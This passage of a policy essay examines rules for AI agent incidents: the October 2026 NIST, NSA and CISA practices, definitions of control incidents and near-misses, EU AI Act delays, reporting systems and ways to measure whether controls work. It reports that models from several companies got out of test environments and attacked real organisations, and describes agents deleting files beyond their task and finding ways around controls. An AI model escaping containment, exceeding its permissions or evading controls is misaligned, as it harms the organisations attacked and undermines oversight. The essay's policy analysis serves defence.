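The same agency can also move quickly. NIST, NSA and CISA published their ten practices for incidents in training and testing on 16 October 2026, 87 days after OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face breach. By then Anthropic, Google, Meta and other companies had also reported that their models had got out of test environments and attacked real organisations, according to *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* (Johnson, 2026). The practices are voluntary and build on existing frameworks, which makes it easier to publish them quickly.

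The document covers, in general terms, preparing for an incident, monitoring agents, stopping them, checking containment before they resume, and telling other people what happened. Johnson reports that security experts said the companies' test environments had lacked technical controls and outside monitoring, both of which the document recommends. This is the clearest case here of events changing a rule, although most of the events happened in tests rather than in products customers were using. Nobody has yet shown that companies following the practices have fewer incidents.

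*Incident Response Practices for SI Agents* (Hale, 2026) is mainly for organisations that train or test agents, and particularly for their work on unreleased models and models with reduced safeguards. It says only that the practices "may also apply" to organisations that deploy such agents. Yet four days later, an NSA press release (2026) strongly encouraged all organisations using AI to adopt them. That advice is too broad, because an organisation such as a dental practice with a booking chatbot would waste a lot of time following it.

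The new definitions are probably the most lasting part. In March filings to NIST, Anthropic and Microsoft had both argued that the existing federal definition of an incident didn't fit an authorised agent that causes harm (Technology Policy Institute, *Securing AI Agents NIST RFI Filings March 2026*, 2026). That definition covers events that endanger information or systems "without lawful authority", as well as violations of security policy. If an agent with permission to delete files deletes the wrong ones, it may not be clear that either part applies.

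The October definition of a control incident includes uninstructed actions that break an operator's implicit limits, so deleting files unrelated to the task could count. The filings, the summer's incidents, or both may have influenced this wording.

NIST, NSA and CISA also define a near-miss, an event that fell short of a control incident but carried a foreseeable or imminent risk of one. An agent finding an open route to the internet but not using it could qualify. Under the working definitions from May, a malfunction counted only if it caused harm, so organisations would have had less reason to record such a case.

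The press release describes control incidents as actions with "real-world impacts" outside the user's intent, but the document doesn't require such impacts. The document also excludes actions caused by prompt injection, because it treats them as instructed by the attacker. The press release doesn't mention this exclusion. Two companies that relied on different texts could therefore produce totals that aren't comparable.

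The agencies acknowledge that severity scores need more work. For now, they ask each organisation to set its own, so two organisations may rate the same problem differently. They also list using AI to test the defences of critical systems as a subject for future work, because the testing agents could do damage.

Parnes (2026), in *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents*, argues that the document leaves the organisations that agents attack dangerously exposed. The criticism seems fair. The practices include coordination with affected parties and a channel for receiving their reports, but they are voluntary and addressed mostly to the organisation whose agent caused the trouble.

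A deadline for telling victims would help. OpenAI's security team had recorded the Medicare breach by 12 August. A 72-hour deadline starting that day would have required OpenAI to tell the Australian agency by 15 August, 26 days sooner than it did.

### Delays in the European Union

The EU passed the AI Act before the standards that companies need to apply it were ready. In May 2023, the European Commission asked CEN and CENELEC to write supporting standards by April 2025. The work ran late, and in October 2025 the two bodies decided that delayed standards could be published after a successful public enquiry, without the usual final vote.

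A month later, the Commission proposed delaying the duties for high-risk uses such as recruitment and credit scoring until December 2027 at the latest. The deadline for AI in products that already have their own safety laws would move back a year, to August 2028.

Companies have a reasonable case for the postponement, because it is hard to prepare for a requirement of "appropriate" security without a standard. But the Act's duty to report serious incidents covers high-risk systems, so postponing those rules would probably postpone some of the reports too. The next version of the standard would then be based on less experience. It would be better to start the reporting duty on time, even if the detailed security requirements have to wait.

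### How often a rule should change

Slow revision leaves bad advice in place, as it did with NIST's password rules, but frequent revision causes problems, mostly for users. Unlike a large bank, a 20-person company may have nobody to follow every new version of MCP, and may discover a change only when its software stops working.

Frequent changes also make it harder to measure whether a rule works. A year-long study needs about 2,300 organisations in each group to detect a fall from 2% to 1% in the share that have an incident each year. If the rule changes after four months, only a third of the incidents will have occurred, affecting 0.67% of one group and 0.33% of the other, and the study needs about 7,000 organisations per group. Researchers could combine data from several versions of the rule, but only if the control stayed essentially the same.

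Even changing the labels makes old test reports harder to compare. LLM06 meant sensitive information disclosure in OWASP's 2023 list and excessive agency in the 2024 edition. An analyst who counts "LLM06" in old reports has to check which edition each tester used, or the count will mix leaked data with agents that had too many permissions. CVE numbers avoid this problem because the catalogue's maintainers don't reuse them. Rule writers could do the same by giving each requirement an identifier that stays the same when its rank changes.

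Lists of attacks can change several times a year, since adding an attack doesn't force anyone to rebuild a product. Requirements should change less often, on dates that companies know in advance, except for urgent corrections. The October practices could work well as an urgent supplement if the agencies later withdraw them or move the useful parts into permanent guidance. If the supplement stays in force alongside NIST's planned new edition of the general incident guide, users will have to reconcile the two.

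### Compulsory and anonymous reports

Revising the rules more often won't help much if the drafters have nothing new to learn from. Compulsory incident reporting is the most obvious remedy, but it can be slow to introduce, as it has been in the United States. Congress passed the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act in 2022. CISA proposed the detailed rule in April 2024 and missed the October 2025 legal deadline for finishing it. The rule reached the White House on 1 October 2026 and was still there in November. Once it is in force, covered organisations will have 72 hours to report a qualifying incident and 24 hours to report a ransom payment. Until then, only civilian federal agencies have to report to CISA.

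CISA has improved its reporting form. Since 9 November, it has asked whether an incident involved malware, social engineering, hacking techniques or an insider threat, and has described attackers' behaviour in terms from ATT&CK, a widely used catalogue of attack methods. Mascellino reports that CISA wants better data to connect incidents that would otherwise look separate. None of the four incident types naturally describes an agent that deletes a customer's database with no attacker involved. Some people would choose "insider threat" and others nothing, so the form would be more useful with a clear category for uninstructed actions by AI.

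A compulsory system also tends to overlook near-misses, because a company has little reason to report an embarrassing event that harmed nobody. Aviation in the United States has a better model, in which pilots can send confidential reports to NASA instead of the regulator that could punish them. NASA's staff can call the pilot with questions before they remove the identifying details. This solves the main problem with fully anonymous reports, which is that nobody can follow up on them.

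Engineers at AI companies could use a similar service. It wouldn't produce incident rates, because nobody would know what share of events people reported. Drafters could still learn from the reports that an agent had found a way around a control they had considered reliable.

Some organizations requested shared records in their March filings. Lockheed Martin and the AI Policy Network proposed a database of AI vulnerabilities similar to the CVE catalogue, and the Agentic Futures Initiative wanted companies to exchange warnings through existing industry groups. Each database record would have to include the model version, tools and relevant settings.

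### Recording which controls were in place

The most useful addition to any of these systems would be a short list of the controls in place when the incident happened. For each control, the form should record whether it was switched on for the action in question and what it did, since a company can own an approval tool that nobody has connected to the mail server. Reports should also cover failed attacks, because otherwise they will rarely include the controls that worked.

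Incident reports with this information could support what medical researchers call a case-control study. They compare people who have an illness with similar people who don't, and look at how many in each group had been exposed to a suspected cause. For AI systems, it might work like this:

1. Researchers collect reports from 60 companies whose email assistants leaked data. Of these, 15 required approval for outside mail and 45 did not.
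2. They find 600 similar companies with no known leak. Of these, 300 required approval and 300 did not.
3. The odds of having the approval step are 15/45, or 0.33, among the companies with a leak and 300/300, or 1, among the others.
4. The ratio is 0.33. If leaks are rare and the comparison is fair, companies with the approval step had about a third as many leaks as they would have had without it.

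This method doesn't require a count of every assistant in use, which nobody has. Insurers could supply the comparison group, because they already ask customers about their controls. The study could still mislead, because careful companies choose more controls and companies without good logs might wrongly appear in the group with no leak. But it would be much better than a list of incidents with no comparison group.

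Companies will hesitate to record that a control was missing, because the victims' lawyers may ask for the form. CISA can already protect some voluntary reports from disclosure under a programme for critical infrastructure. Extending that protection to the list of controls seems worthwhile, provided victims can still get the underlying facts from the company.

### Grading requirements by their evidence

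Drafters could also print a grade beside each requirement to show how strong its evidence is. Multi-factor authentication for the people who use an assistant would get a high grade because good field data support it. A separate account for each agent would get a lower grade because its support is mainly reasoning about how it works. A filter for suspicious text might get a similar grade because its evidence comes from laboratory tests whose results depend heavily on the attacker.

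Busy companies might skip every rule with a low evidence grade. NIST had a similar concern about its priority levels. GRADE, a system that many writers of clinical guidelines use, addresses this problem by rating the quality of the evidence separately from the strength of the recommendation. Guideline writers can strongly recommend a cheap precaution against a grave danger even when the evidence is poor, as long as they say so. Similarly, "give each agent its own account" could be a strong recommendation with modest evidence.

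Each grade would also need a date and a description of the systems tested. Some claims may be impossible to grade highly. Researchers at Princeton told NIST that agents in critical infrastructure need to be reliable 99.9% to 99.999% of the time. Showing 99.999% reliability, or a failure rate below 0.001%, would require about 300,000 independent trials without a failure by the rule of three, and the supplier may replace the model before the testers finish.

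Grading would be most useful when a rule comes up for review. If a requirement has had the lowest grade for three years and takes a lot of work to follow, its supporters should have to explain why nobody has tested it. At present, whoever wants to remove a rule usually has to make the case.
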